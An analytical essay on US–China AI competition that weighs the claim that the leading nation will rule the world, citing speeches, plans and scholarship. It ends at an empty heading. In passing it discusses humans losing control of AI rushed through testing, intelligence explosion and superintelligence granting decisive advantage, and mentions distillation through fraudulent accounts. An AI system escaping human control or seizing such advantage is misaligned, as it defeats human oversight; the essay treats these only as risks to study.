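# Great-power competition in AI and the claim that the leading nation will rule the world

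## The claim, its parts and the terms needed to judge it

The claim that the country leading in artificial intelligence (AI) will dominate all others has two well-known versions. In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He was giving a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump, with China in mind as the rival, said that "whoever wins AI wins". He was at his golf resort in Ireland, answering a reporter who had asked whether the industry should slow down (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump Downplays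 Need to Check AI*).

Neither sentence is an argument. To get from "our country has the best AI" to "our country rules", four things have to be true:

1. One country can gain a clear lead in AI.
2. It can keep the lead long enough to use it.
3. The lead turns into economic, military or political power.
4. That power is enough to dominate other states.

The claim is true only if all four steps hold. If each step has a 75% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 32% (0.75⁴). These numbers are only an illustration, and the steps may all hold or all fail together. For example, if AI took over the work of improving AI and progress accelerated uncontrollably, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, a small lead might very quickly become large and lasting.

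Many of the versions of the claim that people defend are weaker than what Putin said. A country can grow richer through AI, write the technical standards and field a better army without ruling anybody. Trump's wording leaves open what the winner would gain. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson write that lasting military victory would require a country to conquer its competitor, destroy the competitor's ability ever to do AI research, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. A believer in the claim could answer that this standard is too strict, since a state that always gets its way in a crisis dominates its neighbours well enough without conquering them.

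### The step from "leading matters" to "go faster"

Politicians usually conclude from the claim that their own country must speed up. Even if all four steps hold, that conclusion needs a further premise, that going faster will not create a danger that outweighs the prize. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has stated that premise outright. In a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

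A little arithmetic shows what he is asserting. Hurrying pays only if

(rise in the chance of coming first) × (value of coming first rather than second) > (rise in the chance of disaster) × (loss in a disaster).

Suppose that rushing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, and that winning is worth 100 units more than losing. The expected gain is 10 units. If rushing also adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 20 units, and the country does better to take its time. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster will assign a much higher value to winning and may reach the opposite conclusion. But the rival can rush too, and if it speeds up by the same amount, most of the country's gain in its chance of winning disappears while the added danger remains.

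*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of such a race: the rival may win anyway, the contest may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI itself. Haste increases the risk of losing control mainly by cutting into testing, as it did when the US developed the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the case as a warning about AI, although the pressure on the Osprey programme came from schedules and a funding deadline rather than a competitor.

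### How companies make a frontier model

A lead in AI usually means a lead in frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Each is a very large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers.

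Chips are still needed after training, because every answer to a user takes computation, and newer "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they reply. The safety report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost may now be much higher. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast discussion, the former White House official R. David Edelman used a figure of $5 billion or $10 billion for training alone.

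An AI developer needs data, researchers and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models. Data costs almost nothing to copy, and much of it is on the open internet. Researchers change employers and read one another's papers. Advanced chips, however, cannot be downloaded. Each combines a processor made in a leading-edge factory with stacks of very fast memory, joined by a special packaging process. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that in 2025 four American designers bought more than 90 per cent, by value, of the world's supply of that memory and packaging.

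The factories are scarcer still. Virtually every frontier model depends on chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has called his company's output of silicon wafers a tighter bottleneck than electricity, in a remark cited by CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank. In the Brookings discussion, Edelman worried more about power for American data centres. China has more spare capacity on its grid but is short of chips. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. This is why the United States is interested in export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or models to certain countries, or require a licence for it.

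### What leaks out, and what has to spread

Chips may help a country get ahead, but the knowledge that goes into models spreads easily, which affects whether a lead can last. The most obvious way it spreads is through open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Once a model is released this way, nobody can recall it. Edelman compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. This slightly overstates what open models share, since many developers release the weights but not the training data. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones.

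The capabilities of closed models also spread to rivals. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Arbel and Tokson recount that the American company Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that drew more than 16 million exchanges from its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Sometimes a rival needs only to learn that something is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without disclosing its methods, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

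Distillation can help a follower catch up, but it cannot by itself carry anyone past the frontier, because a student model needs a teacher. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the Dutch machines that print the finest chips, where the advantage lies in factories and in skills that nobody has fully written down. Whether an AI lead lasts may therefore depend on whether ideas or industrial capacity is holding back progress at the time.

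A country that leads in developing a technology must also put it to use before that lead becomes power. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a country's firms, offices and armed forces, as distinct from its invention. Scharre points to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. This is good evidence that technology can turn into power, but poorer evidence for Putin's claim, because the winners were many competing European states, and they won by putting machines to use over several generations. Both guests in the Brookings discussion saw the Chinese government as aiming chiefly at diffusion and the American companies as aiming at artificial general intelligence.

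Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. The definition is loose enough for Edelman to say that one could argue some form of AGI already exists, which makes it hard to treat AGI as a finish line. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human expert. It matters most to the last step of the claim, domination, because some writers think it could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

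An American official who speaks of leading in "super intelligence" may now mean only ordinary AI, such as chatbots. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had.

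### Company race, state race, arms race

An AI race is a contest in which the rivals believe, rightly or wrongly, that arriving first or staying ahead is worth much more than arriving second.

Companies can race to reach AGI whatever their governments think. The American laboratories are competing with one another to do so, and private firms own most of the computing equipment. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whose count does not cover every owner. In a race between states, governments try to put their country ahead through subsidies, export controls, military orders or lighter rules for their own firms.

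People easily move from one to the other, and some benefit when they do. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found that the big AI companies adopted the language of national security when the US government asked for advice on its AI plan. He objects that this turns ordinary choices about regulation into questions of national survival. Edelman likewise suspects that the race more often justifies decisions in Washington after the fact than motivates them. Even if both are right about the motives, the claim could still be true.

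"Arms race" has a narrower meaning. Scharre uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 limited the term to cases where rivalry makes two or more comparable, closely entangled countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. AI fell far short of this test in 2020, when by one estimate it made up about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent, of an American defence budget of over $700 billion. In an interview with the podcast host Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent. Most scholars agree with him that the label does not fit. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that they tended to reject "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose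 technology like electricity, but to accept that an arms race in military AI could occur within that competition.

Calling AI a great-power competition leaves open how to measure it. Companies pay for this contest, so a test based on defence budgets will miss it. Epoch AI estimates the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up racing each other even if neither wants to attack. For example, country A might train a model to find flaws in software so that it can fix its own banks, hospitals and military networks before somebody breaks into them. The same model can find flaws in country B's software just as well. B's officials cannot see inside A's data centres, and A has no easy way to prove what it is doing there. So B, which only wants to be safe, buys chips, trains a similar model and cuts its testing from six months to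 two. A's intelligence service reports the build-up. Officials in A who already thought B was dangerous take this as proof, and A cuts its testing as well. Both countries have now spent a great deal without gaining on the other, and each is running a system that it understands less well than it wanted to.

This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in 1978. Scharre thinks it fits military AI much better than "arms race" does, and adds a refinement from the scholar Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, and in some situations a state is right to arm despite that response.

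AI makes the problem harder in one respect, because inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that talk of a race can create the dilemma, because each side takes the other's investment as evidence that the race is real. This is plausible, but they do not show that it drove Washington and Beijing.

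If B is only defending itself, both countries would be better off with restraint that each could verify. If B means to dominate, the situation is a conflict rather than a dilemma, and A's restraint would give B the advantage.

### Which evidence can test what

Speeches, official plans and budgets show whether governments believe the claim and how much they will spend to act on it, but not whether it is true. Tests that compare American and Chinese models help show whether one country has a clear lead and, when researchers repeat them over months and years, whether that lead lasts. Historical cases include technological leaders that kept their position, leaders that lost it, and some that turned it into power over others. However, no earlier technology could do research on its own successor, so for superintelligence there is little evidence beyond strategic argument. Judging the belief that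 a state must hurry requires different evidence: formal models of rivals who trade safety for speed, experiments and crisis exercises, surveys of what experts expect and the public will accept, and the record of what governments and companies did when they thought a competitor was close behind.

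## What national leaders have said about AI and world power

### Putin, from 2017 to 2026

Putin made his remark about AI and ruling the world at an event about choosing a career. *Russia Tries to Get Smart about Artificial Intelligence* (Dougherty and Jay, 2018) describes him chatting with teenagers on stage in a national television broadcast on 1 September 2017. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) has an English text of his opening remarks, which do not mention AI. He urged the pupils to settle on a profession early and warned them that Russia had competitors with larger populations and more advanced technology. He said the country could not keep its sovereignty without "qualitatively new advances". The remark about ruling the world therefore came later in the event, and English readers know it from press reports. In that setting, it sounds more like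 a reason to study computer science than a statement of doctrine.

Putin went on to qualify the claim, in words that most people who quote him leave out. He said that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", according to an Associated Press story carried by Fox News. He promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with the world "like we are doing now with atomic and nuclear technology", The Moscow Times reported. This offer was less generous than it sounds, because Russia sells reactors abroad with fuel and long service contracts, which bring it money and influence. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost would have no choice but to surrender. That was the closest he came to explaining how a lead in AI would become power over others.

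At the time, Russia had "little presence in mainstream AI research", Quartz noted in its report on the lesson. Putin concluded that Russians had to start work at once so as not to "wait in the back of the line". He was warning his audience that another country might take the lead in AI. Three days later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, shared an article about the remark and wrote that national competition for AI superiority would be the most likely cause of a third world war.

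Putin returned to the idea on 30 May 2019, saying that if someone could have a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world", according to *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. This is easier to defend than the 2017 version, because a monopolist has no competitor, while a leader may be only a few months ahead of the next country. He concluded that Russia must secure "technological sovereignty" for the sake of business, living standards and defence. In November 2023 he told the annual AI Journey conference in Moscow that the West must not be allowed to dominate the field, and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy, as GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* reported.

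At the same conference on 26 November 2026, Putin took back most of his original claim, though he did not say that he had been wrong in 2017. Interfax's *Президент предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ в России* reports, in Russian, that he recalled saying almost ten years earlier that a country which achieved leadership in AI would be *vlastelin* of the world, a grand word for lord or master. He said the situation had since changed radically, and that having even the newest generation of AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority or sustainable long-term development", in the translation by Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). To lead, he said, a country also had to reorganise its management, production and social services around people working with autonomous systems.

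He now holds that a lead in AI brings power, the third step of the claim, only if diffusion comes with it. Another remark in the speech bears on the second step, keeping the lead. He said that as AI spread through the economy, it would become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize", according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, a list of the speech's main statements.

Putin had an obvious motive for the change. In the same speech, he complained that the most advanced models cost more and more, that they need giant computing centres, and that banks lending to such projects might not get their money back, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). A president whose country cannot afford to compete at the frontier has a reason to play down its importance. However, Russia was also behind in 2017, when he said the opposite. His fear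 of depending on other countries has not changed. In 2026 he recalled foreign companies that "simply left" and abandoned Russian enterprises, and warned of a day when someone abroad "presses a button and everything stops working". He also objected that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of users. Russia would therefore keep building its own foundation models, the large general models on which other products rest, even though he no longer claimed that owning the best one would make a country master of the world.

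### Trump, from Doonbeg to Shenzhen

Trump first used his slogan when answering a question about AI safety. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agreed. According to the Associated Press, Trump told reporters at his Doonbeg resort the next day that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but did not say what they would be. On the flight home he denied that he was playing down the risks, said that AI would do much more good than bad, and repeated that whoever won AI would win.

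He also argued that winning would itself help to deal with the dangers. This is partly right, since a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that time for testing. But people can lose control of a system before the race is over, and a later victory doesn't make up for precautions that developers skipped earlier.

Trump used the slogan on 22 September in an address to the United Nations General Assembly. The 37-minute speech also covered Iran, migration and the war in Ukraine, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026). In the AI passage, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes at length, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. This answered a call that day by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, for the assembly to agree on guardrails. Trump restated the slogan with his new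 term for AI, "super intelligence", and added, "That's the group that wins." He said that the Department of Justice would watch over AI. He compared it, in economic terms, with the industrial revolution and the internet, and did not mention ruling anyone.

Four days later, after a three-day summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump explained why he would not work with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said as he left the White House, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He likened warnings about AI to climate change and other things he calls hoaxes, and said that people who wanted to slow AI development were trying to "stop our progress".

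Trump made his strongest version of the claim in Washington on 29 September. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said, as quoted by the Indian news agency IANS, "and you're probably not going to have a second place." At the launch of a government website the same day, he said there was "nobody in third place" because the contest was between the United States and China, according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*. Many experts would accept the remark about third place, which describes the present standings, but he gave no reason for his forecast about second place. The second-largest firm in most industries makes good money, and the second-strongest army can still deter the strongest. For second place in AI to be worth nothing, the leader would have to advance so fast that the follower's systems became useless. Believers in an intelligence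 explosion expect roughly that, but Trump has not said that he expects one.

The reasons Trump gave that day were commercial. He argued that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese counterparts, and that it would give away secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

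Trump's government took a less absolute position than he did. By the time he said these things, Washington and Beijing had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for avoiding misunderstandings during AI incidents. On 29 September itself, Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord on safeguards and outside audits. In November he met Xi again in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. The agreement was unexpected given his UN speech, but it does not strictly contradict what he said in September, because two countries can agree on limits without sharing any technology.

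### Xi to his officials and to foreigners

Xi's most useful statements on AI come from meetings of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. Every few weeks an expert lectures to them, Xi comments, and state media publish a summary of what he said. The main readers are officials who need to know what to fund and what to avoid, so these summaries work as instructions, unlike a leader's offhand remarks.

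At the session of 31 October 2018, Xi called AI an important means for China to win the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted China to have firm control of the core technologies, and he told officials to study the risks and guard against them. At the session of 25 April 2025, he called for self-reliance and a focus on applications, and told officials to recognise where China was behind and redouble their efforts. He said AI had brought unprecedented opportunities and risks and could be an international public good. Competition is a clear theme of both sessions, but neither summary contains anything like the phrase "ruler of the world".

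To foreign audiences, China's leaders emphasize cooperation and human control of AI. Their message at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was that AI should not be a "solo performance". Before the September summit in Washington, China's foreign ministry warned that "narratives of threat" and confrontation were hindering AI governance. According to the Chinese account of the talks in Shenzhen, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

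The phrase about a public good and the instruction to guard against risks both come from Politburo sessions, so China's cooperative language can't be dismissed as mere diplomacy. Calling for AI to be shared also fits China's interests. China is short of advanced chips, so it gains when other countries keep technology open, and its companies publish open-weight models, so it gains when foreigners use them. These interests don't make the call insincere. But a state that wanted only a fair share would say the same things as a state trying to gain time, so foreign governments have to judge China by what it does.

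### Three speeches in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the United States led in AI and planned to keep it that way. He said the AI future would be "won by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". He invited other countries to build on American technology and warned that partnering with an authoritarian government would mean chaining themselves to a master who would seize their information systems. Vance's idea of power is more definite than Trump's, because it has the leading country supplying all the others, which then find it hard to leave.

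French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the 2025 AI summit in Paris, worried that Europe would end up buying all its AI from the United States or China. He announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it private, and advertised the country's nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Macron does describe AI as a race, but Europe can avoid depending on American and Chinese suppliers without finishing first.

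Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, co-chaired the summit with Macron. He said AI was "writing the code for humanity in this century", so its governance had to include access for everyone, especially poorer countries, which were short of computing power, skills, data and money. He asked for open-source systems and unbiased data sets. He warned that most of the world might not share in the benefits of AI.

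### Four different prizes

These leaders describe at least four things AI might bring. Only Putin, in 2017 and 2019, spoke of rule over other countries. Trump and Vance speak mainly of economic strength, along with some influence over customers and allies. Macron wants independence, as Putin did in 2026, and much of what Xi tells his officials is about independence too. Modi wants a fair share, and so does Xi when he speaks to foreigners.

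The difference matters because only one country can rule the world, while several can achieve some of the other goals at once. France, Russia and India could all have models good enough to run their own hospitals and armies without needing to be ahead of one another. Economic growth is not zero-sum either, although the profits of a particular market may be. If most governments want independence or growth, the belief that second place is worthless does not describe their aims, and by this field's definition a contest without that belief is hardly a race.

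Countries that want independence in AI and countries that want dominance both buy chips, build data centres and train their own large models, so their aims are hard to tell apart from outside. Xi's demand for core technologies in Chinese hands is a reasonable reaction to American export controls, but an American official can also read it as preparation for a contest in which those controls no longer work. This is the security dilemma again, and a leader's speech about his own country's intentions will not resolve it.

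What leaders say about AI tends to reflect their country's position. American leaders, whose companies are in front, talk about winning and staying ahead, while leaders of countries further back talk about monopolies, sharing and sovereignty. This is a reason to treat their statements as poor evidence about how AI works. Putin was an exception in 2017, when he said the leading country would rule the world even though Russia was far behind. But he was trying to get young Russians to hurry, and making the stakes sound frightening helped him do that.

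### Who promotes the idea of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), published a few months after Putin's lesson, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers in the language of racing. The first is the rhetoric itself, which can make governments less willing to talk and developers more willing to skimp on safety even if nobody is racing yet. The second is an actual race, which adds pressure and a risk of conflict. The third is that somebody wins and holds a great deal of power that nobody else can check. They recommended presenting AI as a shared priority instead. The paper is an argument and has no data on how often race talk has changed anyone's behaviour. It also leaves open the hard question of what a government should do if it thinks a rival really is racing, since that government will expect to lose if it keeps quiet about the race.

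Companies are often suspected of promoting the claim that the leading nation in AI will rule the world, and Abiri's work on their use of national-security language supports the suspicion. Amodei has probably made the most developed version of the claim by a company leader. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued for keeping advanced chips out of China. He wrote that if only the United States and its allies had the strongest models, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Unlike Putin and Trump, he gave a mechanism, which is that AI systems could help make even better AI systems.

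In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all supported a slower pace, and the president responded by citing China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, also cited China, accepting the need for some safety measures but rejecting a moratorium "because we'll lose the race to China". This exchange runs counter to the idea that companies push the race and politicians follow. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, was suspicious of the executives for a different reason. In a post that the Associated Press quoted, he pointed out that they set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it.

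Sacks was partly right. Each company can slow down alone, but doing so lets the others get ahead, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Trump and Johnson apply the same reasoning to countries. Company leaders probably spread the idea of a race partly because it helped them. By 2026, politicians seem to have been using it without those leaders' help, and sometimes against them.

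### How much a speech reveals about belief

Leaders have many reasons besides belief to say that AI decides who wins. Trump was speaking weeks before midterm elections, to reporters who kept asking about danger. Putin was encouraging schoolchildren in 2017 and explaining an expensive national strategy in 2026. Company executives, investors and foreign intelligence services were listening to both of them.

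A leader's statement is weaker evidence of belief when the leader would probably have made it anyway. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a president believes the leading nation in AI will rule the world. Suppose too that a president who believes this would say so in public 90 per cent of the time, and that one who doesn't would still say so 60 per cent of the time, because it sounds strong and pleases donors. Hearing the president say it then raises the probability of belief only to 60 per cent. If the president instead made an awkward statement that a believer would make 50 per cent of the time and a non-believer 10 per cent of the time, the probability would rise from 50 to 83 per cent.

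By this standard Trump's words count for a little more than a slogan usually does. He said the same thing off the cuff in Ireland, on an aircraft, in a prepared speech and in Washington, over 16 days. Nor was it obviously popular with voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken between 17 and 20 September, 55 per cent of respondents said that it would be good to slow AI development, and a Politico poll found that 44 per cent of his own supporters would prefer a pause. But he also had companies and investors to please, and "whoever wins AI wins" is too vague to commit him to any particular belief. His remarks are good evidence that he wants the United States to stay ahead, but weak evidence that he thinks China would be finished if it came second.

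Putin's revision was somewhat embarrassing for him, because he had to quote his most famous sentence on the subject to withdraw it. But it also excuses Russia's position, so an observer should not take it as a confession. Xi's comments to the Politburo are better evidence of what Chinese officials will do than his messages to foreigners, because those officials act on them. But the comments also reach the public through an edited summary, which the party publishes knowing that foreign governments will read it.

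A speech can also worsen the security dilemma, whether or not the speaker means what he says. If the American president says there will probably be no second place, an adviser in Beijing has to consider that the president may be serious, and the cautious response is to spend more on AI and share less.

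## What American and Chinese official plans aim at

Officials write plans mainly for other officials, who then have to fund the work or report on it. So a plan is usually better evidence than a speech of what a government wants, although governments know that their rivals read plans too.

### American plans: dominance in AI, with no mention of AGI

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

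The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, meaning dominance in a technology rather than over other countries. It says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. That ecosystem runs from chips and data centres to models, applications and the foreign customers who build on them. This is the third step of the claim, from a lead to power, in a fairly ordinary commercial form. The plan comes closest to Putin's version in an opening quotation from Trump, which says that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power".

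The American action plan compares the AI contest to the space race, which the United States won. The space race had an endpoint because President Kennedy had set the goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the 1960s. The action plan sets no date and no measure for judging whether America has won, and a country with the largest AI ecosystem would have to keep maintaining that lead.

The American plan aims for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It identifies slow adoption as the obstacle holding AI back, especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare, and recommends a "try-first" culture in American industry. Abroad, it proposes selling complete packages of American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American alliance, and enforcing export controls more strictly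 against rivals. It also calls on intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects and to compare how far American and rival security services have adopted AI.

The early follow-up was modest. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing, lists remotely operated laboratories, a centre to give researchers access to computing power, and a set of open models for science. These projects are useful, but they are not a rush to build AGI.

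The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of 2 June, repeated the goal of "global AI dominance" and dealt mostly with defending computer systems. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were skilled enough at cyber operations to qualify. The order ruled out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing. As of mid-2026, the government was still leaving companies to build frontier models.

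### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the commission recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other work.

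The commission defined AGI so loosely that it would be hard to know when the project had succeeded. It described systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, and in the same sentence said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as good as an ordinary accountant would meet the first description in accounting but not the second.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters at the time that China was "racing towards AGI". The commission's report, almost 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only a handful of times, in the passages recommending the American project, and gave no evidence that China had such a project.

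Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, told the press that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously. The proposal is therefore hard to dismiss as one hawk's idea, but the commission's approval did not make it policy. Congress often does not act on the commission's recommendations, according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Trump's action plan, eight months later, contained no central AGI project.

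The proposal could still affect the security dilemma, because a Chinese official who read it would have seen an American government commission asking for a wartime effort to get AGI first, and might not have known how rarely Congress follows the commission's advice.

### China's targets for 2030

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, six weeks before Putin spoke to the schoolchildren. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with competitors by 2020, lead the world in some parts of AI by 2025, and become the world's "primary" centre for AI innovation by 2030, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. Like the American plan, it aimed for leadership in a technology. Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed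 out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, so the plan was partly an effort to join a push already under way.

The 2017 plan also aimed for AI-related industries to be worth 10 trillion yuan by 2030. In March 2026 the head of China's main economic planning agency cited a projection that the output of AI-related industry would exceed 10 trillion yuan by then. The two figures may not cover the same businesses, and the projection gives only a minimum. Even so, a government that had come to expect AGI before 2030 would probably have named a much higher figure.

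In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which instruct ministries and provinces to build AI into science, industry, consumption and government. AI devices, agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and applications are to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, with use everywhere by 2035. The meaning of 70 per cent penetration is unclear, since a factory with one chatbot licence might count the same as one run by robots. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the numbers as aspirations meant to guide the efforts of party officials and companies. She suggests that output per worker would be a better test of success than the number of robots.

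Even a target that serves as a signal can change what people do. Local governments rushed to build data centres to meet earlier digitalisation targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or any customers. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, describes this in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short comments by specialists. The new Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is partly an attempt to stop this waste.

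Readers disagree about how much that plan, published in March 2026, has to do with AI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in the same collection, counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the previous plan, and concluded that AI had moved from a minor concern to the centre of the government's ambitions. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, counted 30. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, found the plan's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many of the world's best models. The word counts do not settle much, and the dispute over AGI is about a single clause.

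### One clause and two translations

The clause ends a sentence that encourages work on agents, robots and several other kinds of AI. The newsletter translates it as "exploring pathways towards AGI development", while Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina contributor, translates it as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The first translation sounds like a government setting out to build a machine as intelligent as a person, but the second could describe a better chatbot.

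The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can fairly be translated as either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI", which means a system with many uses. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means general, universal or suitable for all purposes. Chinese researchers who are definitely trying to build AGI use the term, and so do officials who want one model to serve a bank and a hospital.

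The clause spread quickly in English. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the Chinese sentence and uses the more dramatic reading, "AGI", in its title. A commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was probably the better translation.

Whichever translation is right, "exploring pathways" is weak language, with no deadline, budget or agency attached. The plan uses more urgent language elsewhere, including, according to Chorzempa, military metaphors about storming "heavily fortified positions". Costigan adds that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention AGI. She infers that officials regard it as a longer-term goal.

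Trump's order on the term "super intelligence" now gives translators in Beijing a similar problem with American documents.

### The case that Beijing wants AGI

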